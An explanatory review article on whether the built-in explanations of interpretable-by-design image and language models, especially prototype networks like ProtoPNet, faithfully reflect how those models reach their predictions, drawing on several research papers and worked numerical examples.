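# How Reliable Are the Built-In Explanations of Interpretable-by-Design Models?

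## What is a built-in explanation, and what would make it reliable?

A machine-learning model is a program that uses rules learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into a prediction. In a large neural network, those rules are millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model labeled one skin lesion "malignant" and not another. Researchers call such a model a black box.

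An interpretable-by-design model produces a built-in explanation as part of the computation that produces its output. For example, a bird classifier might compare a patch of the photograph with a stored patch from its training images, or first score the bird for "black wings" and "hooked bill" and then name the species from those scores. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the explanation as "inseparable from the computation itself". The literature also calls these models inherently explainable, intrinsically explainable or self-explainable. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method applied after an ordinary model has finished training. One common method calculates how strongly the output would react to a small change in each pixel and colours the pixels accordingly.

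*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out several practical reasons why people want explanations. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An American lender that refuses a loan must by law give the applicant its principal reasons. The clinician and the lender are deployers, meaning organisations or professionals that use a model in their own work. The developer, who builds the model or places it on the market (EU law says "provider"), may need the explanation to find out why the model made a mistake. In all these cases a wrong explanation can do more harm than none, because somebody will act on it.

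### The encoder and the head

Some interpretable models are simple throughout. A short list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few patient measurements is its own explanation, because a reader can follow every step. This does not work for photographs, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Designers of deep interpretable models therefore use a neural network for perception and put a human-readable stage near the end.

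Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, divides such models into three components, and Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write essentially the same structure as three functions in a row:

prediction = h(g(f(x)))

Here x is the raw input. The encoder f, usually a deep network, turns it into a long list of internal numbers, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. The layer g reduces the list to a set of scores. The head h, usually a weighted sum, turns the scores into a prediction.

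There are two main kinds of score. In a prototype model, each score measures how close part of the input is, in latent space, to a prototype, which is a stored internal representation, usually of a patch of a training image. In a concept model, each score measures how strongly a concept, meaning a property with a human name, is present. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) points out that ordinary image networks also have a simple head, since they consist of an encoder followed by a linear classifier. So any interpretability a deep model has beyond theirs must come from its scores meaning something to a person.

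An invented example shows where the exact part of such an explanation ends. A model must choose between "cormorant" and "gull" from three concept scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight for cormorant | Contribution | Weight for gull | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Hooked bill | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| White belly | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
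| Total | | | 2.30 | | 1.15 |

The model answers "cormorant", and black wings supply 1.80 of its 2.30 points. This breakdown is exact, and a reader can check it by hand. If the black-wings score drops to zero, cormorant falls to 0.50 and gull to 0.70, so the answer changes to gull.

But the encoder computes the 0.9 through many multiplications that nobody has inspected. If most of the black-winged birds in the training photographs stood on dark rocks, the encoder may have learned to raise the score for dark rock as well as for dark feathers. The 0.9 would then be partly about rocks, and the table would look the same.

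The same gap exists in text models. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each position in a text and then adds up the weighted representations. The sum is exact, but in older text models the representations come from a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries information along. The network can therefore move information from one word's position to another's, so a large weight at the fifth position doesn't necessarily mean that the fifth word mattered.

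### Faithful, or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of an explanation that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. If a developer trains a text generator to imitate the reasons that people write down, its explanations will be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads it alongside a prediction of reoffending.

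Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against mistaking useful explanations for faithful ones. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

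Built-in explanations made of pictures are especially prone to this confusion. Two patches of plumage can look alike to a person while the encoder places them close together for some other reason. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a gap between similarity in latent space and similarity in the input, and reports that crafted noise or traces of image compression could distort a prototype model's comparisons.

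Checking faithfulness also means comparing the explanation only with the model, not with the world outside it. If the cormorant model relies on rocks, a faithful explanation will include rocks. A separate check compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect results on both checks would not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

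### Rudin's case for interpretable models, and the reply

The best-known argument for building explanations into models is in Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal the model, so the original would be unnecessary. A post-hoc explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

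Agreement on predictions would not be enough anyway, because an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could therefore match the scores fairly well and still misrepresent how COMPAS calculates them.

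Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less accurately than black boxes, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but reading the models and then repairing the data brought significant gains. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple, although finding it can take a great deal of computation and expert time.

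For images, she points to prototype networks, whose explanations she describes as "the actual computations of the model". *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced the best-known prototype network, observes that prototypes chosen afterwards to illustrate an ordinary network, by contrast, take no part in its computation, and explanations made from them are not always faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification before anyone trusts it, so they ask that built-in explanations be tested for faithfulness in the same way as post-hoc ones. Attention, for example, was considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on it.

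Rudin's argument holds only for the parts of a model that a reader can see. It holds fully for the three rules, because the explanation includes the whole model. For a deep prototype network, it holds for the similarity scores and the weighted sum but not for the encoder, whose computation the displayed explanation doesn't account for. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that designers often constrain only one part of a supposedly interpretable network and leave the rest a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection is therefore strongest for the models that people need for images and text.

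The readable stage is still useful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a paper on the written reasoning of language models, accepts that an inherently interpretable model does not guarantee faithful reasoning, but adds that transparent computations help people find the spurious steps. It also reports that greater interpretability often reduces performance, so Rudin's view of the trade-off does not automatically carry over from tabular data to language.

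### Four claims in one explanation

Verifying a built-in explanation requires knowing what to verify. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the highlighted words alone are enough to support the prediction, and another checks whether the prediction weakens when those words are removed. In their view, such tests differ partly in what the explanation is assumed to show about the model.

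Take a user who reads "cormorant, because of the black wings", next to a photograph with a box around the wings. That user will normally come away believing four things. (The division is a working one, not a standard list in the literature.)

- *Use*: the quantities on display produced the output.
- *Meaning*: each quantity stands for what its label or picture suggests. When a concept's score carries information beyond what the name says, as with the rocks, researchers speak of leakage.
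- *Place*: the score came from the region inside the box.
- *Completeness*: the explanation leaves out nothing important. In its strictest form this calls for a sufficient explanation, one such that every input matching it receives the same prediction.

An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. In the cormorant model, use holds because the answer is calculated from the scores, but meaning fails if the encoder responds to rocks. The explanation is complete if the screen shows all three scores, since together they determine the answer. It is incomplete if the screen shows only "black wings, 0.9", because the answer can change while that score stays the same. Raising the white-belly score from 0.1 to 1.0, for example, changes the totals to 1.40 for cormorant and 3.85 for gull, so the model would answer gull.

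A recent attempt to turn such expectations into a formal definition comes from Guide Labs, the team behind Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set five conditions, which match the four claims only in part:

| Condition | What it requires | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | Use |
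| Agreement | The explanation predicts how far the output will move when someone changes those quantities or the input, within a stated tolerance | Use |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the changes that the test makes | Use (it keeps the test fair) |
| Interpretation | The human description is accurate about what the quantity encodes | Meaning |
| Coverage | The quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder | Completeness |

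The Guide Labs paper gives its own example of use without meaning, in which a score labeled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Changing the score changes the output exactly as the explanation predicts, but the label is incomplete. Coverage guards against a different failure, in which the concepts and a remainder add up exactly to the output, but the remainder accounts for nearly all of the output. Meeting the definition does not guarantee that people can understand the whole model, as Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs state explicitly.

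No condition specifically covers whether an explanation points to the right place in the input. The closest test measures how much the final output changes when a word is removed from the input. This shows which words affected the answer, but not which parts of the input raised a particular concept's score, which is what a box around the wings in an image is meant to show.

### Testing by intervention

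Agreement contains the basic idea behind most of the serious checks on built-in explanations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a prototype score or a concept score, after which one observes the output. The tester first works out from the explanation alone how far the output should move, then makes the change, runs the model and compares. Guide Labs writes the requirement as

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

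where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the largest error that the tester will accept.

In the cormorant model, the explanation predicts that setting the black-wings score to zero will lower the cormorant total by 1.80. The total falls by exactly that amount, but such a prediction would be exact in any model whose head is a weighted sum. Passing this test therefore confirms only the head's arithmetic.

We can learn about the encoder only by changing the photograph. If the "black wings" label is right, the score should fall sharply when a tester repaints the wings white and leaves the rocks alone, but stay near 0.9 when the tester replaces the rocks with grass. If the score barely moves after the first change and falls after the second, the label is wrong. To test place, the tester compares the effect of altering the inside of the box with that of altering the outside. To test completeness, the tester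 holds the displayed evidence fixed while varying everything else.

The validity condition is needed because these tests can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. A picture of a cormorant with its wings painted white may be one such input, and the model's output would then reflect both the missing evidence and the strangeness of the picture. Guide Labs addresses this problem for text by hiding words during training, so that the model has already processed inputs with gaps. Most image models are not trained this way, so the tester has to look for changes that leave the photograph looking natural.

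Another version of the test needs no theory of what is inside the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Observers see the model's answer with and without the explanation, then predict what the model will do on a slightly different case. The test measures whether the explanation improves their predictions.

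In all of these tests, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because one counterexample refutes a claim about every input, while proving the claim would require checking nearly every input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, and that it is more useful to establish the degree of faithfulness, including for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to act on.

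## Do the prototypes a model shows account for its decision?

Most prototype networks for images are variations on ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* introduced. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species computes its answer entirely from the weighted scores of 2,000 prototypes, but an explanation on a screen has room for perhaps ten. Those ten usually aren't enough to determine the answer, and the user can't tell from the screen when they are.

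### From photograph to prediction

The bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* encodes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell represents one patch of the photograph as a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the model can compare it directly with the list for each of the 49 patches.

For each comparison, the model computes the distance d between the patch and the prototype in latent space and converts it into a similarity score:

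similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε (epsilon) is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. If ε is 0.0001, for example, a patch identical to the prototype scores 9.2, a patch with d² = 0.01 scores 4.6, and a patch with d² = 1 scores 0.7. The score never falls below zero.

Every prototype now has 49 scores, and the model keeps only the highest. That score measures how strongly the prototype's pattern is present somewhere in the photograph. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

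The model then combines these scores into a weighted total for each species, and the highest total wins. Each species has ten prototypes of its own. During the main part of training, the developers hold a prototype's weight at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. A last round of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a gull because it doesn't look like a cormorant". The paper calls the result a scoring sheet. On the sheet for a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scores 6.499 and its wing 4.392. Each of the other 199 species also has a sheet.

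One more step gives the prototypes their pictures. Training moves them freely through the latent space, and a prototype may end up as a list of numbers that corresponds to no photograph. The developers therefore replace each prototype with the nearest patch representation from the training images of the same species. This step, known as projection, ties each prototype to a real image patch. (How accurately the box on the screen marks that patch, and whether two patches that the model scores as similar look alike to a person, are separate problems.)

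Projection could in principle change the model's answers. *This Looks Like That* proves that a correct prediction stays correct if each prototype moves only slightly and the winning total is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the theorem's formula requires a lead of roughly 14 to 16 points, more than the woodpecker's head and wing scores combined, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

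The prototype layer lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same encoder without it, and raised accuracy slightly for two of the six encoders.

### ProtoTree, PIP-Net and ProtoViT

Later designs change how the model finds matches or how it combines them. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, the photograph goes one way if it contains that fork's prototype and the other way if it doesn't, so the absence of a pattern also counts as evidence.

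According to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), PIP-Net normalises the scores at each location across all prototypes, so a higher score for one prototype lowers the others. It then keeps each prototype's strongest match and adds up the matches with non-negative weights, so a prototype can support a class but never count against it.

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, replaced the encoder with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In their model, ProtoViT, each prototype has several small parts that can shift relative to one another, for instance when a bird turns its head. The model compares parts with patches by the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them, and training drops the parts that a prototype doesn't need.

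Ma and colleagues keep the projection step and criticise designs that omit it. Without projection, even the nearest training patch can lie arbitrarily far from the prototype, so a picture of that patch can be a poor guide to what the model compares with the input. ProtoPFormer, an earlier transformer model, omits projection because it lowered the model's accuracy.

### Two penguins with the same explanation

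Interpretable networks had a reputation for faithfulness before anyone had tested most of them. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, listed faithful explanations among the advantages of such networks, but noted that only one of the methods they reviewed, which was not ProtoPNet, came with experiments on faithfulness.

The full scoring sheet would show how the head reached its decision, but Nauta and colleagues complain that reading it means going through 2,000 prototypes to understand one prediction. Developers usually compromise with a top-k explanation, which shows only the k highest-scoring prototypes, for a value of k they fix in advance.

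In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an invented classifier for emperor and royal penguins to show how this can go wrong. The classifier has five prototypes, with names added only for the reader's convenience.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photo A | Score in photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
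| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor total** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Royal total** | | | **115** | **115** |

For photo A, the emperor total is 10×1 + 10×3 + 7×1 = 47 and the royal total is 5×1 + 10×8 + 15×2 = 115, so the model answers "royal penguin". If k is 1, the explanation shows only the royal beak and its score of 8.

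In photo B, the royal beak again scores 8 and no other prototype scores higher, so a top-1 explanation would be the same as for photo A. But the two emperor prototypes now score 6 and 7, which raises the emperor total to 10×6 + 10×7 + 7×1 = 137. The royal total stays at 115, so the model classifies the photo as an emperor penguin. A user who learned from photo A that a royal beak means a royal penguin would predict the wrong answer for photo B.

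Each number in the top-1 explanation is correct, and the royal beak contributed 80 points in both photographs. The explanation's only flaw is that it leaves out the evidence for the other species, which is what differs between the two photographs.

The example also shows that the ranking method affects which prototypes an explanation includes. In photo A, the neck patch scores 3 and the crests score 2, so a top-2 explanation ranked by score would include the neck patch. But the neck patch adds nothing to the royal total, while the crests add 30 points. A list ranked by contribution to the winning class would show the crests instead. That list would look more convincing, but it would still omit all the evidence for the emperor penguin.

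### How bounds on the missing scores give a guarantee

Soria and colleagues propose a replacement, the abductive latent explanation (ALE). An ALE is a sufficient explanation whose conditions concern the encoder's output rather than pixels. For an image with prediction c, it is a set of prototype-patch pairs with their similarities, such that

for every image x: if x satisfies the conditions, the model's prediction for x is c.

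The guarantee begins where the encoder ends, so it doesn't cover whether a high "royal beak" score really comes from a beak.

Checking every possible image is out of the question. The method instead works out how high or low each unseen score could be, and then tests the worst case. Suppose the explanation for photo A shows the two highest scores, 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the emperor neck patch. Because the list runs from high to low, each of the three missing scores must lie between 0 and 3. The worst case for the royal penguin has the emperor beak at 3, the black back and white belly at 3 (that prototype favors the emperor by 7 to 5), and the royal crests at 0. The totals are then

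- emperor: 10×3 + 10×3 + 7×3 = 81
- royal: 5×3 + 10×8 + 15×0 = 95

The royal penguin still wins, so no combination of the missing scores can change the answer. If only the royal beak is shown, the missing scores could be as high as 8, and in the worst case the emperor penguin would win 216 to 120.

So two prototypes are enough for photo A, and one of them is evidence for the wrong species. The neck patch belongs in the explanation because its score is low and no prototype below it in the list can score higher. Photo B needs four of the five prototypes. After three, the royal crests could still score 6, which would give the royal penguin 170 points against 130. A narrow lead generally takes more evidence to secure, and the model's lead is 22 points in photo B, compared with 68 in photo A.

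With hundreds of classes, the algorithm works the same way except that it repeats the worst-case test for every rival class. It adds prototypes from the top of the list until no rival can win.

Soria and colleagues also use geometry to get tighter bounds. The distances between prototypes are fixed once training ends, so a patch close to one prototype can't also be close to a distant one. If a patch is at distance 1 from the royal beak, and the royal beak is at distance 5 from the emperor beak, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the emperor beak. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the emperor beak is then between 0.03 and 0.06, so knowing one distance is enough to show that the patch provides almost no evidence for this rival.

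This bound follows from the triangle inequality. A related method treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype and encloses the intersection of these spheres in a smaller sphere. Both methods collect prototype-patch pairs until the answer is certain, then try removing each pair and keep only those the guarantee requires.

### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average length of a guaranteed explanation, first as a list of top prototypes and then as a set of prototype-patch pairs found with the triangle inequality. The maximum length depends on the number of classes and, for pairs, also on the number of patches per image.

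| Dataset | Top prototypes: correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Maximum | Prototype-patch pairs: correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9 | none sampled | 100 | 6 | none sampled | 1,600 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 37 | 62 | 100 | 7 | 19 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 868 | 941 | 1,000 | 277 | 394 | 1,000 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 1,960 | 992 | 31,634 | 96,040 |
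| Oxford Pets | 68 | 123 | 370 | 749 | 18,130 | 18,130 |
| Oxford Flowers | 194 | 526 | 1,020 | 395 | 974 | 16,320 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 217 | 352 | 2,000 | 671 | 98,000 | 98,000 |

On average, ten prototypes are enough to guarantee the model's decision only for handwritten digits. The guarantee takes 217 prototypes for correctly classified bird images and 87% of the model's prototypes for CIFAR-100.

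Counts of prototypes and counts of prototype-patch pairs aren't directly comparable. A prototype's top score is its maximum over all patches, so stating it also puts an upper limit on the prototype's score at every other patch. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply the prototype counts by the number of patches before comparing. The 217 prototypes for a correctly classified bird then correspond to about 10,600 pairs. The geometric method uses far fewer pairs, 671, but that is still far more than anyone would read.

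Soria and colleagues conclude from these averages that nearly all ProtoPNet explanations are "misleading, or optimistic". The averages support a somewhat weaker claim, because an average of 12 for correctly classified cars is compatible with many individual cars needing ten or fewer. The explanations also mislead only if a user takes the ten prototypes as a sufficient reason for the decision. *This Looks Like That* describes a comparison with the prototypes of every class, so someone who treats the top ten as part of that comparison has not been misled.

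The guaranteed explanations may also be longer than necessary. The worst-case test lets the missing scores take any values within their bounds, including combinations that no photograph could produce. Soria and colleagues also loosened some bounds to allow for known errors in the software that computes distances. For real photographs, a shorter list may often be enough, but nobody has a way to prove it for a given image.

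The guarantee also applies to almost no other photographs, because an ALE of this kind fixes the displayed scores at their exact values, and another photograph will rarely have a royal-beak score of exactly 8. For photo A, with the other scores at 3 or below, the model still predicts royal penguin as long as the royal-beak score is above 6.6. An explanation that reported such a range would tell a user much more about other photographs than one that reports a single value.

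### Longer explanations for wrong answers

Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones on every dataset where the sample included wrong predictions. On Pets and CUB-200, the geometric method had to include every pair to guarantee a wrong prediction. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of an ALE could measure the model's uncertainty.

If longer explanations signaled wrong answers, a deployer could send images with unusually long explanations to a person. But the evidence consists of averages, and for most datasets the averages for pairs come from five randomly chosen images per class. The average explanation can be much longer for wrong answers even when many of them have short explanations. A deployer could also use the gap between the two highest totals, which takes much less computation and is already on the scoring sheet. In the penguin example, the gap and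 the length lead to the same conclusion, and the paper doesn't report whether length adds any information beyond the gap.

### Do other prototype networks do better?

ProtoPNet's need for long explanations may be specific to its design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to four other designs and found large differences: TesNet, ProtoPool, the Gaussian model and PIP-Net. TesNet compares patches and prototypes by angle. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the picture from its highest similarity, which suppresses matches with the background. The Gaussian model gives each prototype a width as well as a position.

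The table shows the average number of prototypes in a guaranteed explanation, with the model's accuracy in brackets. For PIP-Net, it gives the shorter result of two methods.

| Model | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 (82.8%) | 99 (89.3%) | 314 (83.9%) |
| PIP-Net | 103 (80.5%) | 30 (88.7%) | 18 (82.7%) |
| TesNet | 295 (81.9%) | about 16 (93.2%) | 58 (86.8%) |
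| Gaussian | 257 (72.8%) | 63 (87.5%) | 95 (81.4%) |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 (82.5%) |

PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on flowers and birds. On pets, TesNet's are shorter, since 4.4% of its prototypes works out to about 16, compared with PIP-Net's 30, although Soria and colleagues say that PIP-Net has the shortest explanations on all three datasets. TesNet was also the most accurate model on pets and birds, so a shorter guaranteed explanation doesn't have to mean lower accuracy.

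PIP-Net has an advantage because its prototype scores add up to 1 at each patch, so if one prototype scores 0.9, the others share the remaining 0.1. Most of its weights are also zero, so a small set of prototypes determines the predicted class's total exactly, and the algorithm only has to bound the totals of the other classes.

The standard PIP-Net display leaves out that last step. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), it shows the prototypes whose weight for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. These can account for nearly all of that class's points, but they don't establish that it has more points than any other class. A user of PIP-Net therefore faces the same problem as with the penguins, although the missing part is usually smaller.

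Explanation lengths vary widely even for one model and dataset. PIP-Net's explanations on birds average 18 prototypes with a standard deviation of 38, so some photographs need several times the average. The ProtoPNets in the two papers are both about 84% accurate on birds, but their guaranteed explanations average 239 and 314 prototypes over all predictions. A developer therefore has to measure the length on the model in question instead of relying on a published figure.

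Computing time limits which methods are practical. Adding prototypes from the top of the list took around two seconds per image or less on every model. The sphere method took an average of 41 minutes per bird photograph on ProtoPNet, and neither geometric method finished within the time limit on birds for TesNet and the Gaussian model. Soria and colleagues tested the models without pruning. Pruning, the common practice of deleting superfluous prototypes after training, would shorten all the lists.

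### A short explanation or a sufficient one

An explanation of ProtoPNet's answer on a bird image can list ten prototypes, which a person can read, or a few hundred, which are enough to determine the answer. Soria and colleagues regard the second list's length as a finding about the models rather than a weakness of their method, and say that it limits the models' claim to be interpretable. That seems right, because if the shortest list that the method can guarantee has 217 entries, a display of ten can't be the whole reason for the answer, however well the developer chooses them.

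How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The strongest match is enough for a birdwatcher who wants to know which feature to look at next time. A developer investigating an error can work from the full scoring sheet, because software can sort and filter it. The problem matters most for someone who has to decide within a minute whether to accept a prediction, because they can't read 217 prototypes and may take ten good matches as proof that the prediction is correct.

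For such users, a simple improvement could be to show the strongest evidence for the runner-up next to the evidence for the winner. In the penguin example, the emperor neck patch contributes 30 points to the rival class in photo A and 70 in photo B, so two photographs that looked identical in the top-1 explanation would then look different. This would make a close contest easier to see, although many small contributions that aren't shown could still add up.

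The more thorough remedy is to choose a model whose sufficient explanations are short to begin with. ProtoTree is the clearest example. The pruned tree for birds has about 202 prototypes, and a photograph passes 8.3 forks on average and never more than nine. If the model simply follows the stronger branch at each fork, the path fixes the answer, because every photograph that takes the same turns ends at the same leaf. At most nine comparisons therefore make a sufficient explanation, and they need no exact scores, only which side of the threshold each one falls on. (Some of the nine may be redundant, as in any decision tree.)

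A single path through a ProtoTree accounts for its decision only if the deployer runs the tree by following one branch at each node. During training, ProtoTree sends each photograph down both branches with different weights, and every leaf contributes to the answer. Nauta and colleagues report that following only the stronger branch gave the same answer as this soft version for 98.7% of test images. If the software computes the soft version but displays a single path, that path would lead to a different answer in roughly one case in 77.

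The single tree reached 82.2% accuracy on birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but the tree structure may not explain the whole difference, because the tree also used a larger encoder already trained on photographs of plants and animals. Combining five trees raised accuracy to 87.2% and the maximum number of comparisons to 45. The extra comparisons make the explanation harder to read, but a deployer knows the maximum in advance and can decide whether five points of accuracy justify it. With a fixed top-ten display, a deployer can't tell from the list whether the omitted prototypes matter, because it is the same length either way.

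## Do the highlighted patches show what the model matched, and why?

A prototype explanation usually shows each match as a box or heatmap on the user's photograph, paired with a patch from a training photograph. A user will conclude that the score came from the highlighted area, and that the encoder matched the two patches because of what a person can see in both. Neither conclusion follows from how the model computes its answer, because the head uses only the score, and separate software draws the pictures afterwards.

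The box in a standard ProtoPNet display is therefore a post-hoc explanation inside a built-in one, and it has done badly in tests. There are better ways to draw the box, but even a perfectly placed one doesn't show what the encoder responded to inside it.

### From 49 scores to a heatmap

ProtoPNet's 49 scores for a prototype form a 7 by 7 grid called a similarity map. The software has to fill in about a thousand pixels for each score, so it stretches the grid over the photograph and interpolates smoothly between neighbouring scores. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. ProtoTree sets every cell except the highest-scoring one to zero before stretching the grid, according to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023).

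The fine detail in the heatmap comes from the interpolation, not from the model. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) warn that this detail leads non-experts to believe that the method has estimated each pixel's importance. They also point out that the box can be badly wrong when several cells have nearly the same score. Suppose a wing prototype scores 4.0 at the bird's wing and 3.9 at a branch in the opposite corner. The head uses only the 4.0, but the top 5% of pixels may include some from both places, and the smallest rectangle around them would then cover most of the photograph.

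Stretching the grid also assumes that a cell in its top left corner describes the top left corner of the photograph. Whether this is true depends on what happens inside the encoder.

### How much of the photograph one score depends on

Most of these encoders are convolutional networks, in which each layer calculates every value from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 values. The pixels of the photograph that can affect a value are its receptive field. With 3 by 3 windows, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 7 by 7 after three. Encoders also shrink the grid of values, which makes the receptive field grow much faster.

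Carmichael and colleagues report that, in most encoders previously used in prototype networks, the average receptive field of a cell in the final grid was 100% of the photograph. The smallest average was about 70%, in an older encoder called VGG19. A box over 5% of the photograph therefore marks the position of a cell whose value may depend on every pixel. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive fields but never uses them.

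A cell's position can even point to the wrong part of the photograph. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network and a 3 by 3 pixel picture that is black except for a white pixel at the top left. Each layer shifts values one step diagonally down and to the right. The first layer moves the white pixel to the centre. The second makes the same shift but calculates only the four corner positions, so the value ends up at the bottom right of a 2 by 2 grid. Enlarging that grid highlights the bottom right of the picture, although the top left pixel alone produced the score.

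The example shows that the enlarged map is not guaranteed to be right in general. It doesn't show how often trained encoders scramble positions in this way, and many may roughly preserve them. A receptive field of 100% is also only an upper limit, since it includes pixels with almost no influence. Experiments are needed to determine how wrong the boxes are in practice.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

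The first systematic measurements date from 2023 and used the prototype networks of that time. Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% of the photograph, up to 2%, and recalculated the similarity at the same cell. The similarity should fall sharply if the map is right.

They compared the enlarged map with two methods that work backwards through the encoder. SmoothGrad measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the photograph. They multiplied this result by the pixel values. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the values in the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

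The table shows what percentage of the original similarity remained, on average, during the deletions for patches in test photographs. Lower is better. The percentages are converted from the paper's area scores, where 200 means the similarity did not fall at all.

| Model and encoder | Images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
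| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | Cars | 90.5% | 84% | 71% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Cars | 88% | 70.5% | 68% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | Birds, cropped | 71% | 66% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | Birds, cropped | 74% | 68% | 69.5% |

One grid cell covers about 2% of the photograph. With ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels that supposedly made the match reduced the similarity by only 5%. Both alternatives to enlargement did better on every model. The differences are smallest on the cropped photographs, where the bird fills most of the picture, so even a badly placed box is likely to cover something relevant.

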